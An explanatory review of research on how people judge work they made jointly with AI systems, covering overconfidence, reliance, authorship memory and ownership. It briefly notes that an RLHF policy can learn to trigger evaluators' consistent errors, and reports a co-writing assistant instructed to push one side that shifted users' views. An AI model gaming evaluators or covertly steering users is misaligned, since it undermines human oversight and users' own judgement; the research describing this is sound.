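# How people judge AI outputs they helped to make

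## What does it mean to judge work made jointly with an AI?

A *joint output* is a text, program, answer or decision to which both a person and an AI system contributed. The *evaluator*, who judges how good it is, is very often the person who helped to make it. Two fields study such judgements. Researchers in human-computer interaction ask when people follow machine advice and when they should. Researchers in AI safety ask how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, a problem they call *scalable oversight*. Neither field has run many experiments in which co-authors judge their own joint work. In most studies, people judge AI advice or text that they did not help to produce, so applying the results to co-authors is an inference.

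Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University, was in the co-author's position when he used an AI tool to polish a manuscript. The tool silently added a reference to a source that did not exist, according to Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. The journal queried it a few weeks after he submitted. He told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had gone through all the citations because he knew such tools make things up. Several layers of peer review also missed the reference before an editor caught it, CBS News reports.

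So a specialist who knew to look for this fault checked the work he had made with an AI and still missed it. One case can't show how often this happens. Topaz and his colleagues later audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These figures don't measure how often evaluators miss errors, because some of the fabrications did not come from AI and nobody knows how many authors caught one before submitting.

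### Four ways of contributing

"Working with an AI" covers several arrangements that put the evaluator in different positions. A person may prompt a system for a text or a program and edit the result, or write a draft first and have the system revise it, as Topaz did. One could in principle mark every sentence with its author, but the fault may be in a line the person neither wrote nor remembers seeing.

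A person may also reach an answer in conversation with an assistant. Their contributions are then much harder to separate, because the person's questions shape the assistant's replies. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people discuss two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with a language model. They looked closely at 72 conversations in which the person ended up right although the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of the 72, the model argued for the right answer this time and stuck to it, so it is unclear how much credit the person deserves.

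People contribute less directly when they train a system by feedback. Someone who repeatedly picks the better of two replies helps to decide what the system will tend to produce, without writing any of it. Finally, people may supply opinions for an AI to combine, as when each member of a group writes down a view and a system drafts one statement for all of them. Each member is the best judge of whether the statement is fair to their own view, but a poor judge of whether it is fair to everyone else's.

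### One output, or the policy behind it

Feedback introduces a distinction that matters for all four arrangements, between judging an output and judging a policy. A *policy*, in the technical sense, is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to do or say in each situation. Topaz had to judge one output by deciding whether the references in a manuscript were real. Whether he should keep using the tool depends on its policy, and a single manuscript is little evidence of that. Suppose a tool inserts a fabricated reference in one draft out of twenty. A user still has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) of getting twenty clean drafts in a row, and could then easily conclude that the tool never fabricates references. A user can also make the opposite mistake and give up a good tool over one bad draft.

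Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of outputs to train a model, called the policy. Evaluators see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives each output a score r that helps predict which output people will choose. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means near certainty. The developers then train the policy to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Evaluators' random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but their consistent errors end up in the reward model, and the policy learns to produce outputs that trigger them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025),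 in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, note that RLHF depends on people judging outputs accurately, and that unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that merely looks good.

### What makes a judgement reliable

The obvious measure is accuracy, or how often the evaluator's verdict matches the *ground truth*, the independently established correct answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people an AI's advice and asked them whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Three automotive experts set the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice, since its errors could otherwise have influenced them. Ground truth is easy to establish for a suspicious reference, by checking whether the source exists, but establishing whether a whole report is sound may take another expert a week. When the question is what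 people want, there is no outside answer. Jain and colleagues treat people as more accurate than any AI about human preferences by definition.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. The crudest measure compares totals. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for example, subtracts the number of questions a person got right from the number they think they got right, so a positive result means overestimation. The Brier score is a finer measure. It averages the squared gap between the probability a person stated and the actual outcome across all the questions, and a lower score is better.

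A person can be well calibrated without telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who accepts every answer with 75% confidence from an AI that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Something similar happened in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Participants who saw no counter-arguments had better Brier scores than those who did, and the researchers thought this was partly because the first group deferred confidently to a model that was usually right.

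Besides accuracy and calibration, an evaluator of AI work needs discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

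A common way to measure this starts with the answer people give before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases where exactly one of the two answers is right. It measures how often people keep their answer when they were right and how often they switch when the AI was right. This method suits experiments where the AI gives separate advice, but it is hard to apply to joint outputs because a co-author often has no first answer of their own, just as Topaz had no prior opinion about a reference he had never put in.

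### The test an evaluator must pass

A simpler test needs only the AI's answer, the final answer and the ground truth. It compares the evaluator with *deference*, which means accepting the AI's answer without checking it. Deference takes no effort, so any checking ought to do better.

Take questions with two possible answers, and let the AI be right with probability a. The evaluator reverses a share d of its wrong answers, and each of these reversals corrects an error. The evaluator also reverses a share f of its right answers, and each of these creates one. (In signal detection theory d is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate.) The final answer is right in two cases: the AI was right and the evaluator left it alone, or the AI was wrong and the evaluator reversed it. Hence

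final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

Deference scores a. The evaluator beats it only if a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d > a, which simplifies to (1 − a)d > af, or

d/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. An evaluator has to be better at picking out errors, by at least that factor, than at inventing them. Consider someone who reverses 40% of the AI's wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones (d = 0.4, f = 0.1), so that d/f is 4:

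| AI's accuracy (a) | Ratio d/f needed | Final accuracy | Gain over deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.650 | +0.150 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.775 | +0.025 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.850 | −0.050 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.875 | −0.075 |

The person in every row is equally skilled. They add 2.5 points at a = 0.75 but subtract 7.5 at a = 0.95, because with so many right answers, wrongly reversing 10% of them loses more points than catching errors gains. To break even at a = 0.95 with the same catch rate, they would need to lower f, the false-alarm rate, to about 0.02. Even someone who caught every error at that accuracy would make the result worse if they also reversed more than about 5% of the right answers.

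People often fail this test. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, where participants judged an AI's advice and not their own joint work, the AI was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. They therefore overrode about 28% of the correct advice (f) and 39% of the wrong advice (d). The ratio of d to f was about 1.4, but it had to exceed 3 for overriding to improve accuracy. Their final accuracy was about 64%, eleven points below what they would have scored by agreeing every time.

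The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations, were right 66.9% of the time. The gain came mostly from agreeing with the AI more often. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but caught fewer of the errors (35.4% against 43.8%). Schoeffer, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, had shown why this can happen. When people cannot tell right advice from wrong, following it more often, even blindly, raises their expected accuracy. The formula gives the same result for any AI that is right more than half the time. If d and f are equal, each reversal lowers accuracy on average, so the best number of reversals is zero.

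Assessing how well someone reviews an AI's work requires measuring d and f, not just counting overrides. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on human review of AI-built software, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all, and proposes comparing how often the operator overrides the machine with its measured error rate. This is a sensible way to spot rubber-stamping, but a close match is weak evidence of good review. The used-car participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, fairly close to the 25% on which it was wrong, yet about two in three of their overrides rejected correct advice. The paper also proposes planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds, which measures d directly, but measuring f still requires counting false alarms.

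The test makes simplifying assumptions that bias it in different directions. It holds d and f fixed while a changes, but a sensible evaluator who knows that the AI has improved will demand stronger evidence before reversing its answer, which lowers both d and f. The test also assumes that reversing a wrong answer produces the right one. This is true when there are only two choices, but someone who strikes out a bad paragraph can replace it with another bad one, so for open-ended work d should count only successful repairs. Finally, the test treats all errors as equally harmful. Topaz would have lost a few minutes by wrongly doubting a real reference, but a fabricated one did him much more harm. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the required ratio at a = 0.95 falls from 19 to 1.9, which makes a suspicious evaluator useful again.

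An AI system's accuracy also varies from case to case. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from another AI's responses, while people working unaided averaged 75.1%. Across the whole set, deferring to the fact-checker is much more accurate than relying on unaided judgment. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker had the least confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human ratings. An evaluator who knows where the AI is weak can focus on those cases and defer to it on the rest.

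Deferring to the AI is a problem as a general habit because someone first has to find out how accurate it is. The figure of 87.7% exists only because careful human raters had labelled those sentences "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". Evaluators who always accept the AI's answer produce no such labels, so they cannot notice when its accuracy has fallen. If their verdicts then serve as training data, the system is trained on its own errors, approved by humans.

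## Do people know how good their AI-assisted work is?

The participants in the used-car experiment judged advice that an AI had prepared without them. The experiments in this section are closer to the co-author's position, because participants solve problems with an AI and then estimate their own scores, which means judging a joint output.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a pair of studies published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in February 2026. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with a ChatGPT window beside each question, and had to send at least one prompt per question. At the end they estimated how many questions they had got right. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, but their average estimate was 16.50.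 An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.45 on the same questions without AI. The ChatGPT users therefore scored about 3.5 points higher than people without AI, and overestimated their own scores by about the same amount.

The participants also failed the deference test. ChatGPT-4o, the version they used, averaged 13.65 on its own, so the typical participant would have scored slightly higher by copying its answers. About 55% of participants beat that average, which isn't impressive because someone who only copied would probably beat it about half the time.

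### Unaided people overestimate just as much

Study 1 had no unaided group of its own. Study 2 did, and it also promised participants a £0.50 bonus if their estimate came close to their real score. (The researchers paid everyone in the end.) The 452 participants gave these averages:

| Out of 20 questions | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Unaided (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 13.31 | 9.71 |
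| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Errors they expected | 2.87 | 6.38 |
| Errors they made | 6.69 | 10.29 |

ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher than unaided people and rated themselves 3.5 points higher. On average, they allowed almost exactly for the AI's help and were about as overconfident as people working without it. The headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes too far. Study 1 did find about twice as much overconfidence among AI users, but it compared them with people a different team had tested earlier. Study 2 made a better comparison and found no statistically significant difference in overconfidence between the two groups.

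The same overestimate can still do more harm when people use an AI. The ChatGPT users expected 43% as many errors as they made, compared with 62% for unaided people. People who base how carefully they check on how many errors they expect will check too little in both cases, but the shortfall is worse with the AI.

Participants were also bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. When one right and one wrong answer by the same person are picked at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where chance is 50%. In Study 2, ChatGPT users' average confidence was only slightly higher for right answers (86 out of 100) than for wrong ones (83).

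### AI literacy and the Dunning-Kruger effect

In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation. The AI literacy questionnaire's other two scales, on critical appraisal and practical use, had smaller correlations with overestimation, and three of the four across the two studies were not significant. Robin Welsch, the professor who supervised the research, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a stronger claim than these data support. Since participants rated their own literacy, the simplest explanation may be that people who overrate their AI literacy also overrate their scores. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

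A different dispute is about the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the finding that low performers overestimate themselves most. A popular view is that AI amplifies it by letting people who know little produce polished work. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, objects that this view includes only competence and self-assessment. A novice with an AI can write like an expert, so the quality of the output no longer shows how competent its author is. Koch therefore tracks output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability separately. In his model, AI improves output much more than understanding, people rate themselves by the output, and their calibration stagnates or gets worse.

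Study 2 fits the middle step very well, since self-ratings rose almost exactly as much as scores, but it doesn't support Koch's stronger claim that the gap widens. It also can't test the claim about understanding, because nobody retested the ChatGPT users without it. Koch bases that claim on a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without the tutor.

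The evidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears with AI is less clear than the coverage suggests. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts, but in Study 1 by Fernandes and colleagues, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. That difference proves little either way, because some people land in the lowest group through bad luck, and their estimates will look inflated even if they know their own ability. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to separate luck from misjudgment. They found that one upward bias, the same at every skill level, was enough to explain the ChatGPT users' estimates, so the effect disappeared in the model but not in the raw scores. Unaided people's estimates also tracked their skill poorly.

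### Some of the error is about the AI

Participants in Study 1 also guessed how many questions ChatGPT would have solved alone. Their average guess was 17.7, which was about four too many and higher than their estimate for themselves and ChatGPT together. They may have misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves.

If that is right, the size of the error depends on which model people use. ChatGPT-4o got about 68% of the questions right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a perfect score by a later language model. Someone who expected 17 or 18 right answers from a system that good would underestimate it. The four-point overestimate therefore describes people using a 2024 model on these questions, though a similar error could appear on any task where an AI is less accurate than its users think.

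### Misjudging code and time

Programmers have also misjudged the quality of work they did with AI. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. In the LSAT studies, by contrast, performance had risen along with confidence. Codex is long obsolete, so the experiment no longer shows how secure AI-assisted code is.

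Experienced developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, which should be easier to judge than security. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, ran a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects that the developers knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

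The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and its raw estimate for developers returning from the original trial was an 18% speed-up, with a margin of error that included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, which probably lowered the estimate. Developers' belief in a 20% speed-up may therefore be roughly true now, though it was false in early 2025.

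Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error on much smaller tasks. Their three studies, with 2,691 people, used tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. One group was asked whether they would rather do each task alone or with an AI, and chose the AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47% of them. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%.

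People expected the AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the easier versions, using it added 10 seconds. People predicted fairly well how long they would take without the AI (99 seconds against an actual 93.7), but thought working with it would take half as long as it did (43.3 seconds against 86.2). Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, so people may have forgotten to count it.

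The researchers compared group averages, not each person's prediction with their own result, so these gaps don't measure any one person's self-knowledge. Yu and colleagues also counted a single prompt as use, even if the participant was only curious, and having a chatbot on the page makes it easy to try. Their last study partly addresses this by randomly assigning people to do two tasks either with the AI or alone. Those who started with the AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. A little experience with the AI didn't correct the mistake and seems to have made it slightly worse.

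### Forgetting who contributed what

To check the AI's contributions more carefully than their own, authors have to know which contributions were the AI's. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether 184 people could remember this. Participants thought of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering every combination of human and AI work. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the wording were each their own or came from work with the AI.

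| Who supplied the idea, then the sentence | Idea's source right | Confidence about the idea (0–100) | Sentence's source right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI, person | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Person, AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI, AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

Participants were worst at remembering an idea's source when the idea came from the AI and they had put it into their own words. They identified the source correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they claimed most of these ideas as their own. Their confidence barely fell. In both mixed workflows, they were about as confident when wrong about an idea's source as when right, so their confidence didn't help them tell which memories to distrust.

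Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent workflows support memory, and suggest keeping the AI's role stable. But participants could have produced the same pattern without remembering where the ideas came from. They saw only the sentence, not the original idea, so they may have remembered who wrote the sentence, or recognized the style, and assumed that the idea came from the same source. That assumption would be right whenever one source supplied both and wrong whenever the sources differed. In that case, a consistent workflow would make the assumption correct but do little for memory.

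The experiment also made AI ideas unusually easy to forget, because participants could only paste them from the chatbot and delete words, never type them. In ordinary work, people argue with suggestions and rework them, which could make it easier or harder to remember where an idea came from. Still, the result fits the case of Topaz, who had no memory of adding the false reference because he hadn't added it. The experiment did not measure whether people also judge an idea more leniently because they believe it is theirs.

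### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The most popular explanation for why people overestimate their AI-assisted work is that AI text is fluent. Dolan describes an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a smooth explanation makes readers feel they have understood more than they have. Experiments support part of this. Steyvers and colleagues, as summarised by Koch, found in a study of 301 people that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed. Neither experiment asked people to grade a joint output, and Fernandes and colleagues did not vary how fluent ChatGPT's answers were. Fluency also can't explain why unaided people overestimated by the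 same amount.

Aalto University puts more weight on shallow use. According to its press release, most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and so had few cues for judging their answers. The preprint counts 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers. That average of 2.4 per answer seems to conflict with the press release, though a minority of heavy users could have raised it, and about three-quarters of the prompts largely copied the question. More importantly, participants chose how many prompts to send. Among those who described how they had worked, the 31 who treated ChatGPT as a partner overestimated by about 5 points, and the 145 who mostly trusted its answers by about 4. They also chose their own approach, so the comparison is weak, but it gives little reason to think that more conversation reduces overconfidence. Perry and colleagues did find that participants who trusted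 the assistant less and reworked their prompts more wrote safer code, but this is also a correlation, and careful programmers may be more likely to do all of these things.

The experiment on memory varied the AI's part in the work, so there is good evidence that using AI makes people forget who contributed what. The idea that this forgetting makes them overrate the result is still a guess.

### What corrects the error

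Promising people a bonus doesn't seem to make their estimates more accurate. ChatGPT users who were promised one in Study 2 overestimated their performance by 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 in Study 1, although a proper test would have needed a second group in the same study without a bonus.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested telling people about their own AI use. They had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without help. Most practised with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some of them saw a message describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on what they understood. Others could earn more points by asking for less help: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 after seeing an intermediate result, and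 1 after requesting the full solution.

The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full solution, and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test by about 50%. The points had no detectable effect on either. Maier and colleagues also had people predict their test scores, but the accuracy of these predictions did not differ significantly between the conditions. One possible reason is that the messages showed people how much help they had used, but not which of their answers were wrong.

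People can keep records of who contributed what instead of relying on memory. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories that mark the AI's passages, and notes on where ideas came from. They haven't tested either, but a log made at the time doesn't depend on what someone remembers a week later. It would help an author find the parts to check, but the author would still have to judge whether those parts are any good.

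To judge their AI-assisted work accurately, people need to find out which answers were right. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, immediate feedback reduced the AI's influence on people's confidence but did not eliminate it. Users who can look up the right answers can get some feedback by checking a few of their own at random. Suppose someone has finished 20 questions with ChatGPT and believes that three are wrong when seven are, which is about the average in Study 2. If they check five answers, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one error and a 59% chance of finding two or more. If only three were wrong, the chance of finding two or more would be 14%. Finding two or more errors should therefore make them doubt their estimate.

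## Does contributing to an output make people less critical of it?

In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people claimed many of the AI's ideas as their own. This would do more harm if people are also less critical of work they consider their own. They may be, because people overvalue things they have made and accept a machine's forecasts more readily when they can alter them. But people who write or program with an AI feel that the result is less their own, which should weaken any attachment to it.

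Most of the evidence is indirect. The classic studies of attachment involved no AI, the forecasting studies used statistical models, and the studies of AI-assisted writing and programming mostly measured how people felt about the result rather than how well they found its faults.

### People overvalue what they have made

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave each of 52 students a plain black storage box. Some assembled the box, and the others inspected one that was already assembled. Each student then bid for their box, and the researchers drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the random price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than they thought it was worth. The builders bid $0.78 on average and the others $0.48.

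In the next experiment, students who had folded a paper crane or frog bid $0.23 for it on average. Other students, who knew neither the makers nor their bids, offered $0.05 for the same pieces. A third group offered $0.27 for origami by experts, so the makers valued their amateur work almost as highly as outsiders valued expert work.

Makers may bid high for their origami only because they want to keep it. To check this, Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid for it, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. Their own bids averaged $0.19 and their guesses $0.21. They apparently expected other students to value the crane as much as they did, which looks more like misjudgement than sentiment, though a sample of 14 is very small.

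Effort alone did not produce the effect. In a third experiment, 118 students received small Lego sets and bid on their own set and on a partner's:

| What the student did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it intact bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who had taken theirs apart had handled the bricks for longer, so the time spent handling them can't explain the difference. In a last experiment with 39 students, those who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those told to stop two steps early bid $0.59. This comparison is weaker evidence because an unfinished box is a slightly worse product. If the pattern carries over to writing, authors are likely to be more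 critical of their drafts than of their finished texts.

The effect may not carry over well to work with an AI. The objects were cheap, and the bids measured how much people wanted them, not whether they would notice a flaw such as a crooked fold. Norton and colleagues also suggest that people may feel less attached to a project when they share ownership of it with other contributors.

### A little control makes people accept a machine's forecasts

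*Algorithm aversion* is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than they do once they know it makes mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control would reduce it. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

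One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group had the same choice, except that if they took the model they could shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A third could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. The last group simply saw the forecasts and used them as they liked. In a longer working-paper version, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also describe a version with airline traffic, in which people ranked US states by passenger numbers, and one with tighter limits on the changes. The table gives the share of people who chose the model:

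| Experiment | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (288 people) | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline traffic (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores (816 people) | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | – |

Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecast by 2 percentiles as when they could move it by 10, although 2 percentiles is hardly any control when the model is typically wrong by 17.5.

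In both experiments with test scores, people who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model. In the airline results, small changes helped only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. People who could overrule ten forecasts did no better than people who could change nothing, partly because the forecasts they substituted were far from the model's.

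So accepting more of a machine's work is not in itself an error. Contributors who become less critical may even judge better, and the deference test shows when. Suppose contributing to an output makes someone half as likely to reverse any of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Their gain or loss compared with deference also halves. For the evaluator in the earlier table, who reverses 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, becoming less critical raises final accuracy from 87.5% to 91.25% if the AI is right 95% of the time, but lowers it from 65% to 57.5% if the AI is right half the time. If contributing makes people reverse fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones, it lowers their final accuracy however accurate the AI is.

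A fourth experiment in the working paper comes closer to showing that people are less critical of outputs they contributed to. Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts by an assigned method: using the model unchanged, adjusting it by up to 10 percentiles, or using it freely. Afterwards everyone learned their average error. People who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly less among those who could adjust the forecasts, even though people who used the model freely had made larger errors than people who used it unchanged.

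This could mean that people forgive mistakes they helped to make. It could also mean that they had learned how hard the task was by making their own forecasts, which the people who used the model unchanged did not do. Those who could adjust the model were also more willing to rely on it completely in the next round (30% against 12%), which doesn't suggest that they were protecting their own contribution.

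In that second round, people chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model within the limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who used it unchanged were off by 18.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who used the model freely were off by 20.3, and those who forecast without it by 24.5. People's small adjustments therefore did not detectably improve on the model's own forecasts, though the limit kept them from making the forecasts much worse.

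Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) confirmed the basic finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals, and more people chose the model when they could adjust it. Showing people charts of how the model worked had a smaller effect, which was not significant. Of the 68 participants who forecast better than the model, 67 had seen its predictions, and the researchers infer that people can find and correct its weaknesses. But this is weak evidence that the participants knew where the model was wrong, because someone who makes small random changes to a good forecast will also beat it fairly often.

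Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, distinguished control over the outcome, such as modifying a model's predictions, from control over the process. Their results only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces people's aversion to a model, and they reported difficulties in reproducing such experiments with online participants. Letting people choose the learning algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not, and combining outcome and process control worked no better than one alone. Editing an AI's draft is a form of outcome control, while prompting is closer to choosing inputs. If this loose analogy holds, editing should make people more likely to accept the result than prompting does.

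### Working with an AI weakens the feeling of ownership

Psychologists call the feeling that something is one's own *psychological ownership*, whoever owns it legally. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, measured it by asking 31 people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words. Each participant wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo for three others, with a different minimum length for each prompt. They then rated their ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection, which the researchers averaged into one score from 1 to 7:

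| How the participant produced the story | Ownership (1–7) | Minutes spent writing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 5.3 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 |
| Wrote it alone | 6.29 | 9.5 |

The longest prompts were about as long as the stories. Participants found writing them about as mentally demanding as writing a story alone, but still felt much less ownership of the result. This is evidence against the simple idea that people love whatever they work on. However, the model wrote the stories in its own words, and participants could not edit them. In a second experiment with even longer prompts, ownership stopped rising.

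Some people sign AI text without feeling that it is theirs. In an experiment that Joshi and Vogel summarise, Draxler and colleagues asked people to write a postcard, or to edit or choose one that an AI had written, and then sign it. People felt no ownership of the AI's text, but still did not list the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this the *AI ghostwriter effect*. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone feels attached to a text or has checked it.

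Programmers also feel less ownership of work they do with AI. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in the language C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the rest could search the web without generative AI. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the tasks (89% against 69%) but considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the other group. They also remembered less about the tasks and their solutions, scoring 41% against 53% on a test immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. Forgetting may limit their ability to criticise the code more than the loss of ownership does, because someone who can't recall how a program handles an unusual input is less likely to notice that it handles it wrongly.

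Feelings of ownership are also easy to manipulate. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time. (The order varied.) Participants rated their ownership of the AI-assisted texts 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale, though some of this may reflect the difference between an email and a cover letter. Tailoring the suggestions to a sample of the participant's earlier writing raised ownership by about 0.43 points, even though these participants took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. A tool that imitates its user's style could therefore restore some of the sense of ownership that AI assistance removes, without giving the user a larger role in the content.

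Feeling less ownership might make people better critics, because they have less to defend. In three experiments with 651 people, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026, *Made in the Image of the Creator?*) found that creators felt less connected to AI-assisted creative work than to work they had made alone, and reported more guilt, shame and disgust about it. Someone uneasy about a text may examine it more closely, or may feel less responsible for it and not examine it at all. Joshi and Vogel's ownership score includes responsibility, so a low score fits either reaction.

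People's sense of ownership may also depend on when they are asked about it. These experiments on writing and programming measured ownership soon after people finished the work, when they could easily remember what the AI had done. In the memory experiment, people claimed the AI's ideas as their own about a week later. Ownership may therefore grow as memory fades, so an author who felt detached from a report on Monday might defend it as their own the following week. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by asking the same people twice.

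### Co-writing can change what the writer believes

If helping to write a text changes the opinions a person judges it by, they may judge it leniently even if they feel no attachment to it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side, that suggested text as they typed. People who wrote with the assistant argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a survey afterwards were closer to it.

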